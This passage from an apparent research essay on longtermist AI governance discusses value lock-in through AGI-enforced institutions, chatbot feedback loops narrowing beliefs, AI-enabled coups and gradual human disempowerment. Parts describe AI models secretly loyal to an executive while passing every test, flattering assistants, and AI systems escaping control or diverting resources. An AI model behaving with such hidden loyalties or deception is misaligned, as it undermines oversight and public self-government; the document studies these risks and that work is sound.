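In the 2026 thread, one commenter argued for pausing AI development now, partly to give people time to improve how AI systems reason about moral questions. Another thought an international pause in two years would be better, and that pausing once AI could help with the research might be ten times as useful. The first commenter replied that an early pause could make a later one easier. They also feared that AI will improve more slowly at philosophy than at coding or persuasion, because there is no quick and reliable way to check answers in philosophy. Later generations might then get ethical advice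 from AI systems that are very persuasive but no wiser than the people they advise.

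## Lock-in: what could become permanent, and what to do about it

Improving a future in which humanity survives matters greatly to a longtermist only if the improvements last. If every law and moral advance fades within a few centuries, the funder's specialist in digital rights can help digital minds only for the next few generations. The longtermist case for that job therefore depends on lock-in of values, institutions or power.

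### Values, institutions and power

Suppose a world treaty classifies digital minds as property. The values behind it are locked in if everyone who holds power from then on agrees that digital minds have no rights. The institution is locked in if nobody can ever abolish the court that enforces the treaty. Power is locked in if the companies that own the digital minds always control the economy and the armies.

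Any of these can happen without the others. A ruler who lived forever might keep power but change his mind about everything else. A constitution might guarantee elections for a billion years while the voters' values changed completely. A moral belief might outlast every government if parents could design children who were certain to share it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime does. A change of ruler makes little difference if the new ruler has the same values.

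Path-dependence means only that later events depend on earlier choices. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as a stricter form of path-dependence, in which a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable. One of its examples is infrastructure that is difficult and costly to change. But a data centre that commits a region to gas power for thirty years wouldn't count as lock-in by longtermist standards, because thirty years is a small part of the future that longtermists care about.

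Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a more useful definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. For example, a treaty would lock in rights for digital minds if it raised the chance that they will have rights in a million years from 50 to 99 per cent. Raising the chance to only 55 per cent would be a lasting effect but not lock-in.

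There is no sharp line between these cases, so MacAskill prefers to ask about "persistent path-dependence". He means an effect that could easily not have happened, that should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that changes how good we should expect the future to be. A treaty that raised the chance of rights by five percentage points for a billion years could meet all three conditions, whereas a choice of calendar could last for ever without meeting the third.

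### Testing the definition

A constitution with no amendment clause usually isn't locked in. Later generations can overthrow it, ignore it or appoint judges who read it differently, so it removes very little uncertainty about the distant future. The United States Constitution can be amended, but it may have a more lasting effect. MacAskill points out that it has helped liberal values survive in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and sets up AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future.

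An immortal dictator whom nobody can remove has locked in his power, but he might later give it up or change his goals. Ord defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". It is unclear whether this case qualifies, because the dictator can easily change things but his subjects cannot. The definition based on uncertainty applies more clearly, since the dictator's rule narrows the likely futures to those that such a person might choose. MacAskill expects these futures to be worse than average, because the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

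A temporary treaty dividing space could permanently lock in a distribution of power. Suppose two countries split the reachable star systems equally, and the treaty lapses a century later. If neither can capture a system that the other has settled, the equal division will survive, apart from trade and gifts.

Finnveden and colleagues also count human extinction as lock-in, even though nobody needs to enforce it. It would end humanity permanently, but it may leave open whether there will be a civilisation, since another species or aliens could replace us.

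The definition treats very different cases alike, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. A government has locked in its values if it hastily settles on its best guess about the good society and makes that permanent. So has a society that has reflected for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, even if it would still listen to a new argument. Most people who want to prevent lock-in are presumably worried about the hasty government.

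### How AGI could make an order permanent

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers used AGI to set up an institution, it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't argue that anyone will build such an institution.

The founders would begin by recording their goals. A written record would preserve too little, because later readers couldn't ask follow-up questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about technologies they never imagined. The founders could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time questioning them about difficult cases. Later officials could start a fresh copy and ask it what to do.

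Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. In the simplest method, a computer stores every digit several times and uses the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. But a meteor hitting the building could damage all the copies there at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

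But an AI system that runs without errors may still change its goals as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AGI's values are too, new experiences might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could keep returning its AI systems to a tested state and have unchanged copies supervise the experienced ones. For an important decision, it could brief several fresh copies differently and let them discuss the answer. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. If a particular argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop anyone from studying it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

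All this requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. The AI systems would not need to be more capable than humans, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive ways of checking them. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems will probably rule, rather than ordinary human politics returning.

The institution would also need to enforce its rules. Today's governments depend on soldiers, police and workers, who can refuse to obey. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, neither a strike nor a mutiny could bring the government down. The government could also assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, about $10 an hour could rent computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's. That comes to nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched, several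 times the world's average income, so nobody could have afforded to watch everyone. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be under $900. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and a world with AGI might be much richer. A government might not need to watch everyone, as long as it could stop people from building very destructive weapons or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

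Two countries could use the same methods to make a treaty permanent, without either of them ruling the world. MacAskill notes that each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. To do this, they would have to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which requires further research.

The death of leaders has often changed how a country is governed, but AGI could remove this source of change too. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives alone might not change much, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so an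 immortal one would still need loyal machines to protect him.

Ordinary people could also lock in their values by designing their successors. In Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, many people secretly hate the regime, but a government that could design its citizens would have no secret opponents. Even in a democracy, parents who could choose their children's moral beliefs might make the prejudices of their own time permanent. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views.

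Finally, a permanent order would have to survive disasters and rivals. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The risk to an AI civilisation would be even lower, since it could run on nuclear power through years of darkness after an asteroid strike. A world government would have no human rivals, though it might eventually meet aliens.

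Power could become permanent even without a world government if settled star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill calls this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. The defenders' advantage would have to last until there were no important technologies left to discover, because new weapons could end it, as they did for castles and trenches. If it did last, how people first divided up space would matter enormously. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after AGI arrives. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light.

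A government would not need all these technologies at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses the time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. After 27 such periods, it would have ruled for more than a billion years. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 6 per cent chance of lasting that long. If that chance started at 10 per cent and halved with every period, it would have an 81 per cent chance. Its risk of losing power would therefore have to fall very quickly, which is more likely when technology is advancing fast and the government controls it.

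### Do present systems entrench beliefs?

Chatbots may already be narrowing what people believe, though no existing AI system could enforce a constitution for a million years. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this narrowing could happen. People tell a chatbot what they think, and developers train the next version on what people have said. The new version repeats those views to its users, who mistake them for independent confirmation, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

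Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, who all estimate an unknown number from repeated measurements that contain random errors. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI system's belief. A weight of 1 means that the other's belief counts as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group becomes confident of a false answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. The model assumes that nobody notices the double-counting, and Qiu and colleagues add that people may give each source less weight as a group grows.

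They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions on a topic, such as whether a falling population is good for the young. Another copy played an expert who summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the same model played every part, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so real people might respond differently.

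Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three version updates they could study. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, after controlling for other influences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions arrived, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

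The researchers call their evidence preliminary because something else might have changed at the same times. People might also have asked the chatbot about fewer subjects without their beliefs narrowing. And a year of messages can't show that a belief has become permanent.

By contrast, in a newer simulation from *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), language models instructed to be neutral weakened echo chambers and drew groups away from extreme views. Developers' instructions to a model may therefore matter more than the feedback loop itself. But a population that agrees on moderate views has still lost some variety of opinion, and moderate views can be wrong.

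Experiments show that chatbots can change people's moral views, at least for a while. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from fixed moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences. Afterwards, people leaned towards the view of the chatbot they had talked to. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules (down from 0.90 just after the conversations) and by 0.73 in how strongly they favoured good consequences (down from 0.98). These are large effects, but they were measured over only two weeks.

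Chatbots can also weaken people's existing beliefs. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44 per cent of participants said that talking to a language model had changed their views on political questions. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. But *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined chat logs from people with delusions and found that a model in which person and chatbot reinforce each other fits better than one in which only one influences the other. The logs came from people who already had delusions, so they don't show how common this is.

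Personal assistants might slow people down by tying them to their past views. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values move towards whatever suits current conditions at a rate w, and towards the assistant's picture of them at a rate α. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by that speed multiplied by

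(α + λ)/(λw).

With the paper's standard simulation settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), this multiplier is 40, compared with 20 for someone with no assistant. If the assistant's influence, α, rises to 0.5, the multiplier rises to 120. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the multiplier falls to 24.

Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in, but in the model the person catches up once conditions stop changing. The model uses no data from real people. It also assumes that some set of values suits each state of society best, so someone who kept their democratic values as their country turned fascist would count as badly adapted. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

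Some technical remedies look promising. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to keep track of where reports came from. After a single observation was retold eight times, the models' confidence had drifted about 90 per cent less than with ordinary training. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, report that when AI systems learn from AI-written text over ten rounds, using a more diverse set of models reduces the loss of accuracy and variety. Both results come from controlled tests, but they suggest that developers could weaken the feedback loop.

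### Whether effects wash out

A good deal of history supports Hutchinson's and Mogensen's doubts about lasting influence. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. Mary I ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed it within a few years. New technology has also disrupted established values. Farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

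Attempts to destroy a set of values have sometimes had longer-lasting effects. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. That doesn't show the crusade changed the value of the distant future, since other people may have come to hold similar views. But it may be easier to remove an idea for good than to establish one.

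MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues similarly point out that a society with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering a state it will never leave has a 99 per cent chance of doing so within 5,000 years. This supports the idea that something will eventually become permanent, but it doesn't show that people today can influence what. If lock-in is another 4,000 years away, the effects of our efforts may have faded by then. The case for acting now therefore depends on AGI making lock-in possible soon.

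Even an AI system with fixed goals might apply them differently over time. Suppose the founders tell it to protect "persons", and centuries later some digital minds merge and share all their memories. The system would have to decide how many persons there are, and fresh copies of the original might disagree. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but they can't rule out every source. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid difficult questions by giving up progress. They also allow that institutions willing to study philosophy might all end up with similar goals, in which case their starting values would matter much less.

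Values built into AI systems might also disappear through competition. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who can use an AI system that commits them to cooperating. The system makes cooperation possible, but selfish people gain more from it, so the share of people who care about cooperating falls until nobody uses the system. Cooperation can survive if people can refuse to deal with one another. The system's decline depends on people being free to stop using it, which a government seeking permanent control wouldn't allow.

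Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021) he listed this among the weakest parts of his argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since worked out the mechanisms in much more detail. They think a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, though they are confident only that the probability is at least 20 per cent. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement that combines how likely lock-in is with how much it would settle.

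### The parity argument

The case for putting extinction first also depends on something lasting, because preventing extinction this century has enormous long-term value only if humanity then survives for a very long time, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. Humanity might become that secure by settling many star systems or by setting up a world government that keeps dangerous weapons out of everyone's hands. But star systems that are safe from disaster may also be safe from conquest, so the groups that settle them could keep power indefinitely. A government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could probably prevent its own replacement too. Survival therefore seems unlikely to become secure without other things, such as who holds power, also becoming permanent.

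This doesn't show that improvements last as long as humanity does. Suppose that in each century humanity has a chance r of going extinct, and a legal reform has a further chance d of disappearing. On average, humanity will last about 1/r centuries, but the reform will last only about 1/(r + d). If both chances are 0.1 per cent, humanity lasts about 1,000 centuries and the reform about 500. If d is 10 per cent instead, the reform lasts only about ten centuries.

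Space settlement could also reduce r much more than d. Humanity survives if one of a thousand settlements survives, but a ban on slavery protects only the people in settlements that keep it. Scattered settlements with no common government might all start with the same laws and gradually abandon them. The parity argument is stronger for the division of power between settlements than for the laws inside them, because under strong defence-dominance each group keeps its territory by default.

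MacAskill makes a related argument about AI takeover. Preventing a takeover has long-term value only if human rule would be better than AI rule. Someone who thinks we can't predict how good different civilisations would be has no basis for believing that it would. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone who can make that comparison couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

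A sceptic could answer that the gap between humans and AI systems is larger and easier to foresee than the gap between two human governments. MacAskill replies that human-led futures probably also differ dramatically in value. That would make the choice between them important without making the better one easy to identify. The sceptic can therefore work against AI takeover and stay out of contests between governments without contradiction, but must give up the claim that nobody can predict anything about the quality of the distant future.

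### Delaying, preventing and improving lock-in

If lock-in is possible this century, the funder could try to delay it, prevent it or improve what becomes permanent. For the treaty on digital minds, delaying lock-in might mean having the treaty expire after twenty years, so that governments have to reconsider it. Preventing lock-in might mean not letting AI systems that nobody can overrule enforce the treaty. Improving what becomes permanent would mean accepting that some treaty will be permanent and making sure it protects digital minds.

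Delay is useful if people learn something in the meantime, such as whether digital minds can suffer. But it can also help whoever is already in charge. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders might want extra stability just to live out their lives in safety. Once they had built central enforcement and systems for checking on AI, it might take little more to stay in power for thousands of years. A temporary freeze therefore needs a way of ending that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people running it.

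Few people would want to prevent every kind of lock-in. Someone who thinks slavery is always wrong has no reason to want future generations to be free to bring it back. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might also be good to make some basic human rights permanent. A ban on a weapon that could destroy civilisation would also need to be permanent, because a single use at any time could be fatal.

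Preventing bad lock-in may itself require something permanent. Suppose a free society has a 1 per cent chance per century of falling to a permanent tyranny. Its chance of falling would be about 63 per cent over 10,000 years and almost 100 per cent over 100,000. To stay free, the society would need a lasting institution that could stop would-be tyrants. But an institution with that much power might be captured or become tyrannical itself, and the features that protected it from its enemies would also make it hard to remove.

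Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise: an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, AI systems could permanently enforce a ban on torturing digital minds but leave questions of ownership and voting to later generations. Someone would still have to decide who gets a vote, and that might be the most important decision if digital minds could multiply quickly. MacAskill also warns that a world that commits to only a few minimal moral rules could be drawn into locking in much more.

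Few of these ideas are ready for the funder to act on. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says that the case for this work depends on how convincing the concrete actions are, and he calls his own proposals only potential ones at this stage. The funder's choice also depends on how soon lock-in might come. If governments are unlikely to hand enforcement to AI systems for decades, the specialist in digital rights could spend several years studying which minds can suffer before recommending any law. If governments are about to sign a permanent treaty, she would have to argue for protection or an amendment clause now, with whatever evidence she has.

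## Power held by a few people, and gradual loss of human influence

The digital rights specialist's arguments matter only while voters, legislators and judges have some influence over the treaty. Those groups could lose that influence even if no AI system ever rebelled. This could happen through extreme power concentration, in which a very small group uses AI to gain control that no one else can check. It could also happen through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

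### Coups without soldiers

Loyal AI systems could help people seize power as well as keep it. Today a coup fails if enough soldiers, officials and technicians refuse to help. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI systems could replace these people.

The most overt way to seize power with AI is to make AI workers loyal to one leader. A head of state could order the army to train its AI systems to obey him personally instead of the law. Every machine that replaces a soldier removes someone who might have refused to fire on a crowd, though the change might look like routine modernisation. Once the machines outmatched the remaining soldiers, nobody could stop him from cancelling elections.

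Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. An executive at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test while covertly serving him. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile, Rose Hadshar (2025) points out that outsiders might not be able to detect the loyalty if the company's models were far more advanced than theirs. Later models might have it too, and armies and ministries could then install systems that secretly served the executive.

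A group could also gain power through exclusive access to the best AI systems. A company that automated its own AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster. Its leaders would then have millions of AI strategists and hackers with expert skills, while everyone else relied on older models. They might take over another country's military systems, persuade officials to give up power or build weapons in secret. Hadshar admits that some of this sounds like science fiction.

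The evidence for all these routes is indirect, since nobody has carried out such a coup. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stand aside. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one government, and no government today makes all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar therefore treats a coup as one step towards extreme concentration of power, or as the last step if power is already very concentrated.

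The plotters might also lose control of their AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check.

### Gaining control through wealth and information

A rich enough group might not need a coup to take power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to convince a lot of people that it is at least acceptable. AI workers would remove that need. As they replaced people, income would also shift from those who work to those who own the AI.

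A single company might outgrow the rest of the world economy. According to Hadshar, no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. Suppose one reached 1 per cent and then grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 3 per cent. It would produce half the world's output after about 20 years and 99 per cent after about 40. But it would have to stay ahead for four decades, during which rivals could copy its technology and governments could tax it or break it up. Hadshar thinks such complications make this outcome less likely, though still possible for a well-coordinated company or country. The leader in AI might also be the first to claim resources in space.

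Control over information could help a group in any of these efforts. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company called Apex, which is the first to automate AI research. The United States government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. The president later tries to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse if he succeeds, and citizens' own AI assistants tell them, when asked, that the merger is good for the country. He fails, and Apex's executives then shape every major decision without staging a coup.

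Such advice could be biased without anyone intending it, if a company happened to train its models in a way that favoured its interests. Hadshar calls distorted information the least studied of the dangers, and people may prove quite good at resisting persuasion.

The experts Hadshar spoke to disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or distorted information matter most. She worries most about combinations of them, since wealth can buy influence over the news, and a confused public is slower to notice a coup. Power may also stay widely distributed. If automated research speeds up progress only slightly, rivals will catch up, and competition could give everyone access to cheap and capable AI. Most powerful people today would lose if one small group gained control, so they have a strong reason to resist. Hadshar considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning,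 but doesn't give a probability.

### The democratic case against it

People can object to concentrated power without making any claim about the distant future. On a democratic view, people are entitled to a say in the decisions that shape their lives and to some way of removing rulers who decide badly. Extreme power concentration would take both from almost everyone alive. It would therefore wrong billions of people even if the regime collapsed after twenty years and had no lasting effects. Kind rulers would still wrong them, because people would have no say in those rulers' decisions and no way to remove them.

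People who reject the first premise and value democracy only because it tends to produce good government still have reason to worry about concentrated power. The Khmer Rouge, whose leaders had unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Hadshar, like MacAskill, expects that people willing to seize power will tend to have other bad traits. Even well-meaning rulers would have no incentive to keep serving everyone else once their power was secure.

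Almost 6 billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. One reason for the funder to worry about future dictators as well is that those people can still strike or refuse to fight, while a government with AI workers and soldiers would have no reason to fear either. Work on the danger from AI is also very neglected. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on it and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

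Longtermists have a further reason to object to such a regime, because AI could make it and its moral blind spots permanent. Rulers who wanted to find out what is right might reflect more than an ordinary society would, but they would draw on a narrow range of experience.

Concentrating power could reduce some other dangers. A company without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and a single world power would have nobody to fight. But before anyone held that much power, rivals who believed that the winner would rule everyone might take enormous risks to avoid losing. Regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers without a dictator, though they might work less well.

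The rulers might also treat people well. AI could produce so much wealth that they could make everyone rich at almost no cost to themselves. Dictators often torture dissidents and censor newspapers because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to do either. But rulers can be cruel out of spite or fanaticism, and nobody could remove those rulers either. Hadshar finds the hopeful arguments plausible enough to consider but not particularly compelling.

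Attempts to prevent concentration of power could also backfire. Publishing a detailed plan for an AI-enabled coup could help someone carry one out. If everyone suspects everyone else of plotting, some may try to seize power first. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power, but may make it easier for officials. Hadshar therefore favours measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits that look for secret loyalties and rules requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do. One reader of her profile thought it should also have recommended banning superintelligence for now. Hadshar replied that concentration of power might become dangerous before anyone built a superintelligence, so a ban might have to start with less capable systems.

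### When states no longer need their people

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state has little reason to listen to its citizens once it no longer depends on their taxes, and that the same is true of an army that no longer needs soldiers or a company that no longer needs staff. Their co-author David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

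The gradual loss of human influence could begin with ordinary business decisions. One company replaces its accountants with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. Managers then find that the AI makes better decisions than they do, so they let it decide. Wages fall across the economy, and the government comes to rely on taxes from a few AI companies. The government also has AI systems draft its laws because people are too slow.

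Culture might change in the same way. In the past, a culture could survive only if it kept its members alive and productive. If machines did all the work, ideas that were terrible for people could spread without weakening the economy. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and could learn to exploit their audience's weaknesses.

Losses of human influence in one area could then cause losses in another. Suppose most people live on payments from the state, and a large AI company wants the government to loosen its rules on replacing human officials with AI. The government depends on the company's taxes, so it agrees. AI-written articles present the change as progress, and fewer voters object. With fewer human officials, the next change meets less resistance. Duvenaud expects many people who live on state payments to become something like full-time activists, because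 lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries that live on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments get most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after their citizens. According to the paper, most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. This describes Saudi Arabia poorly, since its government spends a great deal of oil money on its citizens, though it holds no national elections. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one after oil made it rich. These examples suggest that governments that don't depend on their citizens' work for income may never give them influence, but they don't show that citizens who already have influence will lose it. The paper recommends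 that governments tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so, which makes sense if influence is easier to keep than to regain.

There is some evidence that AI can weaken people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with language models for signs that using them leads people to misunderstand reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. The paper calls this situational disempowerment and suggests how it might lead to gradual disempowerment, which would be more permanent and widespread. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams come to act on values that aren't their own, an increasing amount of important work will serve the wrong values. The conversations can't show whether this is already happening across the economy.

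*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on an AI adviser. It defines her disempowerment as

value she could have secured with no adviser − expected value of what actually happens to her,

with both measured by her original goals. Suppose she could have secured 100 with no adviser. After years of taking advice, she could secure only 60 by herself. If the adviser remains good and gets her 120, the result is −20, so she is better off than if she had never used it. If the adviser stops serving her and she has to fall back on her own choices, she gets 60 and the loss is 40. Her goals haven't changed, but she has less to fall back on. This shows how reliance could be dangerous even while the advice is good, though the model doesn't establish how quickly real people lose their independence.

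### Whether people would see it coming

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that most people could lose influence, but he asks how the few who own the companies and run the states would lose theirs. He argues that if alignment works, these few will have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and that there may be only a few dozen of them, so they could agree to stop. He guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the post introducing Kulveit and colleagues' paper also thought that power was more likely to become concentrated among a few humans than to be lost by everyone.

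Davidson's main economic argument is that people who lose their wages can still own shares, and AI systems can invest on their behalf. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to humans, though probably to a small number of them. Davidson found little in the paper about why AI systems would come to own capital.

Whether every company has a human owner makes a large difference to humanity's share of capital. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all capital, and companies that belong to no human own the rest. Capital earns 10 per cent a year. Humans spend a fifth of their income from it, so their capital grows by 8 per cent a year. The companies reinvest everything, so theirs grows by 10 per cent. The human share falls to about 59 per cent after a century and 19 per cent after two. If every company has a human owner, humanity's share can't shrink in this way. A law against AI systems owning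 property might therefore do a lot to protect that share, but it wouldn't stop a few humans from owning nearly everything.

To address that too, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without having to ask the government for it each year. But property rights also depend on the state. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage. If her labour were worthless and the government took her investments, she would have nothing left.

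Jan Kulveit and Duvenaud use the history of monarchy to argue that ownership and formal authority can outlast real power. Kulveit pointed out in reply to Davidson that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud added that English aristocrats missed out on most of the wealth created by the Industrial Revolution, even though they had owned all the land before it. Another commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II lost his throne to a rival. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen if they didn't. The history shows that a title doesn't guarantee power, but it is weaker evidence that all humans could lose power to machines without a fight, because the kings lost theirs to other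 people.

Kulveit also asks whose interests the government's AI systems would serve. If they served the state as an institution, its leaders might come to approve whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. Davidson replies that leaders would notice the first problem and change the systems' goals. Another author of the paper thinks they might notice and accept it. A ruler might be content to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and not mind what his AI did afterwards. If some rulers accepted this and gained an advantage, others would have to do the same to keep up. Even rulers who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to share the benefits.

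A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives two possible reasons for this disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues might doubt that everyone would get an AI loyal to them, even if one were cheap to build. Or they might think people would lose power even if everyone had one. The first worry is easier to defend. Companies may prefer to sell assistants that flatter people, and an assistant that must obey the law might tell its user that the government needs sweeping reform but refuse to help her force it to change. The second worry requires that people lose power through competition or bad bargains even though they know exactly what is happening to them.

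Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs. Their AI systems don't seek power but do spend some resources on things that people have no reason to value. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't, so it becomes fashionable to say that AI systems should pursue their own projects. Most people avoid truthful assistants because their warnings sound like insults. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99 per cent of resources for their own purposes. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. But he doubted that culture would change so much when nobody was dying of old age, and he still thought coups and misaligned AI were greater dangers.

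He also argued that people could wait and deal with the problem as it emerged, since it would be slow and they could use AI to help. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how waiting might fail. Public outrage over the wrong issues makes human debate look inefficient, so governments leave more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and although they can still vote, voting no longer changes much. The sequence is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that each step must follow from the one before.

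Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organise long before it does. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

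His criticism suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence. A revolt could fail, or lead to emergency powers for whoever promised to end it. And a general strike can stop an economy only while that economy needs human workers. This gives the funder a reason to strengthen unions, courts and legislatures before AI can do most jobs.

### Three test cases

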